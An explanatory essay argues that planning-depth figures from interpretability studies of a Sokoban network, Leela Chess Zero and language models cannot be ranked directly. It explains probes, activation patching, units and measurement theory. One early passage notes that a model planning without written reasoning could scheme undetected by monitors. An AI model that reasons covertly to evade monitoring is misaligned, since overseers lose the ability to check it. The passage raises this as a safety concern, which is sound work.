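# Why planning depths measured in chess plies, puzzle steps and language tokens cannot be ranked directly

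## What planning depth means and how it is read from a network

Planning depth is how far ahead a system plans, measured by the number of future actions, its own or an opponent's, that bear on what it does now. In a program that searches through possible moves, the programmer sets this number or can look it up. A trained neural network has no such setting because nobody wrote its planning procedure, if it has one. Researchers have to find the depth by examining the network's inner workings or by testing how long a problem it can solve. Several groups have done so since 2024, and readers may want to rank their results.

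The largest number comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose internal state predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports seven moves for the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looks for future actions inside language models doing Blocksworld, a task of restacking coloured blocks, in plans of up to six actions. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports five to eight steps for language models that search for a path through a graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that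 Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku often represents a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in it, a depth of about one line of verse.

| System | Headline figure | Unit | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban network | about 50 | step (one square walked) | probe, plus interventions |
| Language models on graph tasks | 5 to 8 | edge | answers better than guessing |
| Leela Chess Zero network | 7 | ply | probe and activation patching |
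| Language models in Blocksworld | up to 6 | action (one pick-up or one stacking) | probe |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | about 1 | line of verse | interventions on planned words |

The Sokoban network's planning depth is numerically seven times the chess network's, but it plans seven times as far ahead only if a square walked in a box-pushing puzzle is equivalent to a move in a chess game.

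People want to compare planning depths partly to learn whether networks acquire general look-ahead or only large collections of rules of thumb, and partly to support oversight. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and Xu and colleagues point out that reading this text is a useful safeguard only as long as models cannot reason well without writing it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that plans without writing anything down could scheme without alerting its monitors.

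### Networks and forward passes

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives better outputs, for example by predicting the next word more accurately or winning more games. Nobody programs in a rule such as "consider the opponent's reply", so if the trained network does something similar, that behavior came from training.

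A network does its arithmetic in layers. The first layer turns the input into lists of numbers, each later layer computes new lists from earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for every legal chess move. The lists in between are the network's activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer keeps a separate list for every position in the input. In a language model, a position is one small piece of the text. Leela is also a transformer, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains that its positions are the 64 squares of the board. Each activation is identified by its layer and position, so researchers can read or replace the numbers there.

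A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Leela's network proposes a move in a single pass, while a language model needs one pass for each piece of text it writes. The model adds each piece to its input and runs again, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The Sokoban network carries activations over from one step of the game to the next, so its plan can improve along the way. When researchers write that a model plans "within a forward pass", they mean that it plans during one such run, without writing intermediate notes.

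### What counts as planning

In the simplest sense, planning means choosing an action with later ones in mind. Men and colleagues contrast it with greedy choice, in which a system considers only the next action and picks whichever looks best.

Other definitions are stricter. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several candidate plans and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. They report strong evidence of a plan in their Sokoban network but very little evidence of search. For language models, Hanna and Ameisen require that an internal representation of a future word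 both cause the model to write that word and shape the words leading up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an" instead of "a" because of the word to come.

A network can meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, it may store a sequence of actions that extends much further ahead than any comparison it makes between alternatives. A depth figure should therefore be reported with its definition.

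### A probe, step by step

In an invented game of three moves, a robot stands before two hooks, one holding a red key and the other a blue key, and it can carry only one. It takes a key, walks down a hall, and opens the door that matches the key. Behind each door is a winding passage, different on every map, and a fallen beam blocks one of the two. A network steers the robot and gets a map of the whole building as input. On one map, the beam is in the blue passage, so the right moves are red key, hall, red door. The keys themselves give no reason to choose red, so to choose well at the first move, the network has to take account of the passages, which come after the third.

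Watching the robot take the red key on one map settles little, because a coin toss would get it right half the time. A probe is a way of looking inside. It is a small classifier, separate from the network, and researchers would use it like this:

1. Run the network on several thousand maps and save the activations at one layer just before the first move.
2. Let each game finish, and note which door the robot opened at the third move.
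3. Train the classifier to predict the door from the saved activations alone. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "red" if the total is above zero.
4. Test the classifier on maps that played no part in its training.

Suppose it names the right door on 95% of the new maps, where guessing would manage 50%. Then the activations at move one carry information about move three. In a longer game researchers would ask the same about the fourth move, the fifth and so on. Accuracy tends to fall with distance, as both Men and colleagues and Cruz found, and the depth is the last move at which it still clears the bar that the researchers have set. (A stricter bar gives a smaller depth for the same network.)

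The classifier might work out the answer from the map itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues check for this with a baseline, a second probe that gets only the raw input. If the probe on the activations does much better than the baseline, the network must have computed part of the answer. In the key game the baseline should do badly, because no weighted sum of map squares can trace a passage that winds differently each time. Keeping the probe simple also limits what it can work out by itself. Ma and Rui (2026) warn in *Where's the Plan?* that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by memorising labels.

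### Activation patching, step by step

A probe only reads. Activation patching changes something and watches what happens: researchers overwrite activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, in the standard description that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give. In the key game, again with invented numbers, it takes three forward passes:

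1. Run the network on the original map. It gives the red key a probability of 90%.
2. Make a second map, identical except that the beam now lies in the red passage. Run the network on it and save the activations. This time the network prefers the blue key.
3. Run the original map again, but at one address, say a middle layer at the position of the red door, put in the activation from the second map. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

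If the probability of the red key now drops to 20%, the activation at that address carried the difference between the two maps, and the network's choice depended on it. If the probability stays at 90%, the choice did not depend on that address alone. Researchers repeat the third pass for many layers and positions to chart where the relevant information is at each stage of the computation.

The chess studies report the effect as a drop in log odds. For a probability *p*, the log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 90% corresponds to about 2.2 and 20% to about −1.4, and the patch in the example lowers the red key's log odds by about 3.6. This scale is useful because it also shows changes near certainty. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but it reduces the odds by a factor of about ten.

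The second map should differ only slightly from the first. If it differed in twenty ways, nearly every patch would change the output and nobody could tell why. For the same reason, Jenner and colleagues look for small changes to a chess position that should affect look-ahead but leave shallow rules of thumb mostly unaffected.

In the key game, the red key always goes with the red door, so a probe for the third move may only be detecting the network's choice of first move, and a patch in a late layer may only swap one finished choice for the other. A real experiment must avoid this problem. In chess, the third move can be tested separately from the first because the two moves often end on different squares. Jenner and colleagues could therefore patch the third move's square by itself.

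Researchers can also edit activations directly instead of copying them. Lindsey and colleagues turned down the internal signal for one planned rhyme word and turned up another. Taufeeque and colleagues shifted the activations of their Sokoban network until the probe gave a different direction for a box, then checked whether the box went that way. As in patching, if the behaviour changes to match the edit, the network was using what the researchers edited.

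Xu and colleagues measured their five to eight steps without either tool. They set tasks that require tracing a path of known length, allowed no written reasoning, and credited a model with a given length if its answers beat guessing by a statistically reliable margin. The equivalent in the key game would be to count correct keys over thousands of maps. Such a test shows that the model used whatever it computed, but its depth figure is only as reliable as the evidence that the task has no shortcut.

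### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose the key-game network stores "the red passage is clear" in two places, one at the door and one at the hook, and its later layers use only the copy at the hook. A probe will find this information in either place, but overwriting the copy at the door won't change the network's output.

Ma and Rui found this situation in language models that complete rhyming couplets. They could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but replacing those activations redirected the rhyme in only one of the models they tested. The others relied on the last word of the previous line throughout. Hanna and Ameisen give the simpler case of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far ahead, though the task requires no planning.

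In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations. They caution that drawing conclusions from the presence of this information still requires care. A depth that rests on a probe alone is best taken as the distance over which future actions are *predictable* from the network's state, since the network may not use all of that information.

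Patching can produce the opposite error. Cruz notes that it may miss effects spread over several components. His probes detected information about the opponent's moves, but patching did not show conclusively that the network used it. A future move may therefore still affect the decision even when patching shows no effect.

### Units and branching

In the table, a ply is one move by one chess player, so a full move, by White and then Black, is two plies. Cruz and Jenner and colleagues write "move" where chess players would say ply. A step is one action as the task's designer defines it. Walking one square in Sokoban is one step, and picking up a block and putting it down in Blocksworld is two. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, and an edge is one of those lines. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Lincroft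 and colleagues mention a model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

None of these units fixes the number of options at each decision, which is called the branching factor. In a tree that starts from one point and splits into three at each level, the branching factor is three. The second level down has 3 × 3 = 9 endpoints, one for each possible sequence of two actions. In general, *b* options at each of *d* decisions give *b*^*d* sequences, so two decisions with thirty options each give 900.

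Many of those options may not be worth considering. If one of the three at every point is a clear blunder, or leads to the same result as another option, two remain, and the tree shrinks from nine endpoints to four. The effective branching factor is then two. All of these trees have a depth of two, whether they have four, nine or 900 endpoints.

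## What would have to be true for two depth figures to be ranked

The headline figures invite a short argument: 50 exceeds 7, so the Sokoban network plans further ahead than Leela's. The arithmetic is fine, but the conclusion follows only if five other things are true:

1. Both figures count the same kind of thing.
2. A step in Sokoban is worth as much as a ply in chess.
3. The researchers used the same test, with the same threshold for success.
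4. Neither test stopped short of the network's limit.
5. Each figure describes the network itself, and would have come out the same with other puzzles or more computing time.

If one of these premises is false, the Sokoban network may still plan further, but the two numbers are weaker evidence that it does, or no evidence at all, depending on which premise is false.

### Reach and dependent steps

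"How far ahead" a network plans can mean two things. One is reach, the distance, in some unit, between the present and the latest future event that the network's internal state represents. The other is the number of dependent steps, where the network can work out each step only from the result of the one before.

Someone who writes a dentist's appointment in a calendar fifty days ahead has a reach of fifty days but has worked out nothing about the days in between. In a treasure hunt with seven clues, each hidden where the previous one points, the player has to solve seven dependent steps, even if the hunt takes only ten minutes. Reach and the number of dependent steps can also differ within a single task. A plan to walk fifty squares down a straight corridor has a reach of fifty squares, but the single decision to "keep going right" covers them all.

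The 50 and the 7 are both reaches, so the first premise is in better shape here than it would be if one figure were a reach and the other a number of dependent steps. But people who conclude that one network "plans further" usually mean that it works more out, and reach is a poor guide to that. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a Sokoban network builds its plans. It stores future moves in grids of activations laid out like the board, where a high value at a square means that a box there will get pushed in a particular direction. It extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. If both ends grew by one square per round, a route of fifty squares would take about 25 rounds to complete. (That is only an illustration, since the real network need not extend its plans at that rate.)

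So the Sokoban network could have a longer reach than the other network but fewer dependent steps. Ranking the two networks on dependent steps would require measuring those steps in both.

### Renaming the actions

Suppose network A plays a game on a grid where one action moves its piece one square, and a probe can read its actions up to 12 ahead. If the game's designer then counts every two squares moved as one action, network A's depth falls from 12 to 6, even though the network and what happens on the board are unchanged.

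Network B plays a different game and has a depth of 8. A led 12 to 8 before the renaming, but B now leads 8 to 6. If both networks played the same game, the renaming would have halved both figures, and A would still lead 6 to 4. A change of unit therefore preserves a ranking within one task but may change a ranking across two tasks, because one task's designer can rename its unit without the other doing the same.

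Chess players already have two names available, since seven plies are three and a half full moves. For Sokoban and chess the break-even point is 50 / 7, or about 7.1, a figure that comes from plain division and from no study. If one ply is worth fewer than 7.1 Sokoban steps, the Sokoban network is ahead. If it is worth more, Leela is. So the argument doesn't need a step to equal a ply exactly, but it does need some limit on how much more a ply can be worth, and the numbers 50 and 7 contain no information about that. (One reason to think a ply is worth more is that a chess player usually has many more options.)

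The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* says that science has little use for observational statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. "The Sokoban network plans further" is such a statement until someone establishes how to convert between puzzle steps, chess plies and language tokens.

### What kind of scale depth is

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers leave them as useful as before. The more of these changes a scale allows, the less we can learn from its numbers.

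| Scale | Changes that do no harm | What one can compare | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | swapping any labels | same or different | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | anything that preserves the order | also more or less | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | also sizes of differences | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | also ratios, such as "twice as much" | length |

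20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit, because length has a true zero.

Stevens put counting among the ratio scales. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call it an absolute scale, because a collection has only one correct count and there is no unit to choose. For planning depth, the difference is mostly about when the unit is chosen. A designer can define a step in different ways, but the number of steps is fixed once the definition is set.

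Within one task, it makes sense to say that a reach of six steps is twice a reach of three, but the network that reaches six isn't necessarily twice as good at planning. Going from six plies to seven may be much harder than going from one to two, so depth counts may let us rank networks by ability but not measure how much better one is than another. Stevens makes a similar point about intelligence, which psychologists assess on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales.

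A ranking needs only an ordinal scale, which sounds undemanding, but both networks have to be on the same one. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky worked out what this takes in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), and Luce and Suppes summarise the theory. It starts from a procedure that shows which of two objects has more of some attribute. For mass, one puts the objects on the two pans of a balance and sees which side sinks. Write *a* ≽ *b* for "*a* has at least as much as *b*". This relation has to be connected, so that *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a* holds for every pair, and transitive, so that *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c* together give *a* ≽ *c*. Numbers then represent the order if

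*f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* ≽ *b*.

For a measure that adds up, like mass, there must also be a way to combine objects, written *a* ∘ *b*, such as putting both in the same pan, with

*f*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

The studies of Sokoban and chess provide no equivalent of the balance, no procedure to show whether a fifty-step Sokoban plan or a seven-ply line of chess is the longer piece of planning. The addition rule would be even harder to satisfy because it treats the fifty steps as equal units. A step down an empty corridor would have to contain as much planning as the step that settles which box goes first.

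Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to the use of Stevens's classification in the design of statistical software and argue that it ignores decades of work in data analysis. Rizza (2025) holds that measurement theory still lacks an adequate philosophical account. These disputes matter less here than they might seem to, because renaming the actions can reverse a ranking of 50 above 7 regardless of which statistics are legitimate.

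### No known conversion and no possible conversion

Calling steps and plies "incommensurable" could mean either that we don't know how to compare them or that they can't be compared. The two cases call for different responses, so the word alone is not enough.

The term "incommensurable" goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no whole-number ratio relates the side of a square to its diagonal, which is √2 times as long. Ruth Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the two lengths do share a scale, the real numbers, which the Pythagoreans didn't have. Mineral hardness is a similar case. The Mohs scale only records which materials scratch which others, but later methods put hardness on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

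The claim that no conversion exists between plies and steps must mean that no fact about the networks or the tasks makes one conversion rate more correct than the others, since anyone can declare that a ply equals five steps. Showing this would require an argument, for example that two equally good ways of matching plies to steps give conflicting rates and that no further fact could settle which is right. The renaming example supports only the much weaker claim that no conversion is known. It shows that the raw counts don't contain the conversion rate, but other facts might still supply it.

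Two depth figures might still be ranked even if they never had a common unit. *Incommensurable Values* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) notes that the Pythagoreans could see that a square's diagonal was longer than its side, although the two lengths have no common unit. Chang therefore uses "incommensurable" for things without a shared unit and "incomparable" for things that stand in no comparative relation to each other. *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Thomas Kuhn, who made "incommensurable" famous in the philosophy of science, likewise insisted that incommensurability doesn't imply incomparability.

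Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* is mainly about values such as justice and pleasure, but one of its requirements applies to measurement generally. A comparison must specify the respect in which things are compared. A stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in mass, length or some other respect. "Plans further" is incomplete in the same way. If the respect is "number of actions, as each task's designer defined them", the Sokoban network plans further, by 50 to 7, but that isn't very interesting. If it is dependent steps, nobody knows which network plans further. If it is lines of verse, the question doesn't apply to either network, and Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. If it is as vague as "amount of foresight", it may be neither true nor false that one network has more until somebody defines the phrase.

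### Where the threshold falls

Even a correct exchange rate would not help much if researchers measured the two depths in different ways. Suppose probes predict the future actions of networks A and B with the following invented accuracies, where guessing would score 0.17.

| Actions ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
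| Network B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Network A has a depth of 1 at a threshold of 90%, 4 at a threshold of 50%, and 6 if the probe only has to beat guessing. A reader who saw "1" in one paper and "6" in another could easily think the figures came from different networks.

Applying one threshold to both networks helps, but their order may still depend on which threshold is used. B's depth is 2 and A's is 1 at 90%, but A is deeper at 50%, by 4 to 3. Because the curves cross, anyone who calls one network deeper has to say why one threshold matters more than the other, or else report the whole curve.

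Another problem with "better than guessing" is that it depends on how much data the researchers have. Suppose network A's accuracy seven actions ahead is 0.20, which is 0.03 above guessing. On 100 test positions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 0.04, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On 10,000 positions, the standard error is about 0.004, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the measured depth rises from 6 to 7 without any change in the network.

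The real figures come from different thresholds. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their probe gets at least 90% of box moves right 50 steps in advance. Cruz describes his probe's accuracy for the seventh chess move as considerably low, though better than the same kind of probe achieves on a random network. Using the same threshold for both could only widen the gap in the Sokoban network's favour, because a 90% threshold could only lower the chess figure and a looser one could only raise the Sokoban figure.

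The probes also predict different things. For a given square, the Sokoban probe predicts one of four directions or "no move", while the chess probe predicts which of 64 squares a piece will move to. An accuracy of 90% is harder to reach on the chess task, and adjusting the percentage can't correct for this. Some of the chess evidence, such as the patching results of Jenner and colleagues, doesn't involve accuracy.

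### Caps and running conditions

Cruz's longest puzzles had seven moves, so his data could not have produced a figure above 7. A figure at such a cap is only a minimum. The ranking still holds if only the larger figure is a minimum, since "at least 50" exceeds 7. But if the smaller figure is a minimum, the order is unknown, because "at least 7" might mean 60. Leela's low accuracy at the seventh move makes 60 very unlikely, and Cruz thinks that move is near the network's limit. However, this evidence comes from how accuracy changes from move to move, which the figure alone doesn't show.

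The last premise is that each figure describes the network rather than the test cases and conditions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Jenner and colleagues selected tactical chess puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves. Even among such puzzles, Cruz found that patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect with one pattern of destination squares and barely any with another. For Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels and left out the first five steps of each game because the plan is still forming then. They also found that the plan gets longer and more accurate when the network has more time to compute.

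The figure of 50 comes from a network that has already been running for several steps on hard Sokoban levels, and the figure of 7 comes from a network that gets a single forward pass on selected chess puzzles. If this premise fails, the argument can support a conclusion only about those two situations and not about the networks in general, because the order might be different on easy Sokoban levels or in quiet chess positions.

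### Whether a rough order survives

Two planning depths could be ranked without an exact common unit if every reasonable conversion between their units gave the same order. A whale is bigger than a mouse by length, weight and volume, so nobody has to choose one of those measures to rank the two animals. Some gaps between planning depths may be wide enough for the same to hold.

Chang's work partly supports this reply. She argues that a very good example of one value is plausibly comparable with a very poor example of another, even if the values themselves are incomparable. She also allows for imprecise units, which give a range instead of a single number. An exchange rate between plies and steps could be imprecise in this way and still allow a ranking.

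The reply has to pass a test, though. Its defender should list the conversions that somebody could reasonably defend, and do so before checking which network each one favours. The order survives if the same network comes out ahead under all of them. For conversions that multiply by a constant, this is easy to write down. Let one ply be worth *k* Sokoban steps, where *k* lies somewhere between *k*_min and *k*_max. The Sokoban network leads throughout only if

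50 > 7 × *k*_max,

which requires *k*_max to be below about 7.1. If the depths are uncertain too, because of thresholds or caps, the lowest defensible Sokoban figure has to exceed *k*_max times the highest defensible chess figure.

Suppose reasonable people could put *k*, the number of puzzle steps one ply is worth, anywhere from 1 to 20 (an invented range). Seven plies would then be worth between 7 and 140 steps. A depth of 50 steps falls inside that range, so its order relative to seven plies depends on the choice of *k*, and the two can't be ranked. A depth of 500 steps would rank above seven plies for any *k* in the range.

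Being unable to rank a Sokoban network with a reach of 50 against Leela does not show that the two are tied. If they were exactly equal, a reach of 51 would put the Sokoban network ahead. But 51 is also inside the range, so the order is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on incommensurable values describes the same pattern in choices between careers, where slightly improving one career does not make it the better choice. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such cases incomparable, roughly equal or vague.

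Most of the disagreement will be about which conversions are reasonable. Excluding every *k* above 7 guarantees that the Sokoban network ranks first, so anyone who does this should explain why a ply can't be worth eight steps. Constant rates also leave out conversions based on dependent steps, under which fifty squares of corridor and fifty squares of tight manoeuvring would count very differently. With a fair list of conversions, the ranking will probably be partial. A network that plans only one Sokoban step ahead would rank below Leela, but many closer pairs would have no order.

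## Chess plies in Leela Chess Zero

Converting Leela's seven plies into another unit requires knowing how they were counted. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network takes account of the third move in a line of play, and Cruz followed longer lines to the seventh in the same network. Both papers count the opponent's replies as well as the network's moves, starting with the move the network is about to play, so the seventh move is the network's fourth.

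### Where the network might store a future move

Leela normally plays with a search program that explores a tree of continuations and uses the network to decide which branches look promising. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and studied only the policy network, which takes a single board position and gives a probability for every legal move. A bot that plays from such a network alone has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

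The network scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in the same way, on the squares where those moves start and end.

In the main example, White moves a knight to g6 (column g, row 6). Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook's move two plies later. If the network looks ahead, its internal representation of h4 should contain information about that move before White moves the knight.

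### Evidence for the third move

Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much weaker network doesn't. They patched one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board on which the right move no longer works. In the early layers, patching the square where the two boards differed had the largest effect. In the late layers, patching the first move's destination did, as expected, since the output depends directly on that square. In the middle layers, patching the third move's destination also had a large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

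For comparison, the largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. Using the largest of 61 effects favours the other squares, but the third move's destination still has more than three times the effect.

They also looked for how this information reaches the first move. Leela is a transformer, and it passes information between squares through components called attention heads. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and each weight sets how much information one square receives from another. Of the network's 360 heads, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect under patching. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was for information passing from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

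Jenner and colleagues then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that information about a later move feeds into the present choice, though the network may well use other routes in the remaining puzzles.

Another group of heads connects squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test. In the example, this would keep the network from detecting what a rook on h4 attacks. So the network seems to use both the third move and some of its consequences.

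The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the first move's. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The score depends partly on the puzzles, which have only one good move for the player at each turn and a fairly predictable reply. In a position with several good replies, no probe could predict the third move reliably, because the move would depend on which reply the opponent chose.

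### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz reused these puzzles for lines of five moves and collected about 2,200 more puzzles for lines of seven. He labels each line by its destination squares, adding a new digit whenever a piece lands on a square that no earlier move in the line has used. The knight sacrifice has the label 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. Three moves to three different squares have the label 123.

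These labels turn out to matter a great deal. The effect of patching the fifth move's destination depends on how the third, fourth and fifth moves relate to each other:

| Example | What happens in the last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11223 | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | strong |
| 11234 | all three moves go to different squares | moderate |
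| 11233 | the opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | barely any |

The third move follows the same order, and the seventh follows it loosely. Head L12H12 contributes more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, contributes more in other lines.

The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its destination has a small effect in most of the puzzle sets, and the probe only slightly outperforms the random-network baseline.

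The single figure of seven therefore combines three different levels of evidence. A reader who required a large patching effect, a known route and an accurate probe would report a depth of three plies. One who accepted a clear patching effect in the favourable patterns would report five, and one who accepted anything above random would report seven.

None of this shows that the network works through the line one ply at a time. In some sets, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's, skipping the third move's square. The network must have found the fifth move somehow, but neither paper gives the full procedure, and Cruz says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

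He does find that L12H12 responds to the same patterns whether they occur at moves 1–3, 3–5 or 5–7, and he takes this as a sign of a general mechanism. The finding would also fit a network that recognises "sacrifice, capture, follow-up" as a single familiar pattern wherever it occurs in a line. A seven-ply line could then consist of three overlapping patterns, and the network might need closer to three dependent steps than seven.

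### More than one line

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. Cruz also looked for positions in which the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. About 600 of some four million puzzles met all his conditions.

If the network compares the two lines, damaging its information about one should help the other. Cruz found this when he patched the first move of the rival line, but this would be expected of any network that has to divide its probability between two moves. Patching the rival line's *third* move often helped too, which suggests that the network compares where the two lines lead. These results come from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

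*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds some support with a different kind of evidence, from a larger Leela network. The study broke the network's activations down into separate features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square", and compared the 100 features that mattered most to each of the two most probable moves in a position. The two sets overlapped by about 7% on average, so the network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel.

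Depth does not measure how many lines a network considers, since a network that follows one line for three plies has the same depth as a network that follows two lines for three plies. Cruz's test used lines of three moves, so it is no evidence that the network compares alternatives as far as the seventh move.

### Counting to the seventh move

The moves in these puzzles alternate. The player makes the first, third, fifth and seventh, and the opponent makes the second, fourth and sixth. Each of the player's moves therefore has several correct descriptions:

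| Name in the papers | Plies, including the present move | Plies beyond the present move | The player's own moves, including the present one | The player's own future moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd move | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5th move | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7th move | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

For any odd *n*, the *n*th move in a line belongs to the player who is choosing a move now. That move is *n* plies deep if the present move is counted and *n* − 1 if it is not. Counting only that player's moves, the corresponding depths are (*n* + 1)/2 and (*n* − 1)/2.

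Cruz writes that the network can process information about board states "up to seven moves ahead". This is correct if one counts from the current board to the board after the seventh ply. But the seventh move is only six plies after the first, so a reader who takes the phrase to mean seven moves after the first is off by one. That error is a seventh of the figure, though it would hardly matter at a depth of 50.

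Leaving out the opponent's moves changes the count much more. Seven, six, four and three all accurately describe the same finding. The break-even rate of 7.1 Sokoban steps per unit of chess assumes a count of seven. With six, four or three, it rises to 8.3, 12.5 or 16.7 steps (again by simple division). Sokoban has no opponent, so someone comparing the two games could reasonably include the chess opponent's moves or leave them out.

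### Whether an obvious reply is a planned step

The choice between these counts depends partly on whether the opponent's replies are steps in the network's plan. There is a good case for including the reply to the knight sacrifice, because the rook's move gives mate only after the pawn on h7 has left the rook's column to take the knight. A player who forgot the capture would think the pawn still blocked the rook's path.

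However, Black has only one possible reply, so it involves no decision, like a square of straight corridor in Sokoban. The puzzles contain many such replies. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which the weaker network already gave the opponent's best reply a high probability. In 83% of them, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because the opponent takes a sacrificed piece. Cruz applied a similar rule to the shorter lines but dropped it for the seven-move puzzles to have enough of them.

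What the network does with the opponent's replies is less clear. Cruz's probes could read them, but patching the separate square of a second or fourth move had no significant direct effect in any puzzle set. The fourth move was also harder to read than the fifth. One might expect the opposite if the network worked out the line in order, since the fifth move depends on the fourth. Perhaps, as Cruz suggests, the network stores replies in a less direct form than the player's own moves.

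Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons why patching shows so little. The replies may be obvious, or the measure may miss their effect. The researchers looked for a fall in the log odds of the right move. But if a patch erases the network's information about the opponent's best defence, the attack looks at least as good as before, so the log odds should not fall. A better test would use a tempting move that fails to a single strong reply. If erasing that reply made the network more likely to play the bad move, that would show the reply had been part of its reasoning.

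Lin and colleagues studied a position where White's queen can give mate by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave that move a probability of 28.75%. When they copied the signal for "the opponent's rook defends this square" onto h7, where it was false, the probability dropped to 9.32%. So information about what the opponent could do in reply affects the network's choice. But the signal describes which squares a piece defends now, and it needn't represent a particular move two plies into a line.

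They also traced the network's reasoning in a mate in two with the same knight and rook moves as in Jenner and colleagues' example. At g6 the network represents that the pawn on h7 defends the square, and at h4 it represents the rook's coming attack, which then feeds back to g6. The network thus represents Black's reply as a defended square. Whether that counts as a planned step depends on whether a planned step must be an explicit future move or can be just the information that makes the move predictable.

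*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes image and video generators trained to play chess by marking moves on a picture of the board. The video model draws up to eight consecutive plies, including the opponent's replies, so anyone can check each reply against the best one. However, the researchers chose this length for the videos. In play, they use only the first move and run the model again after the opponent has answered, because the real reply may differ from the one in the video.

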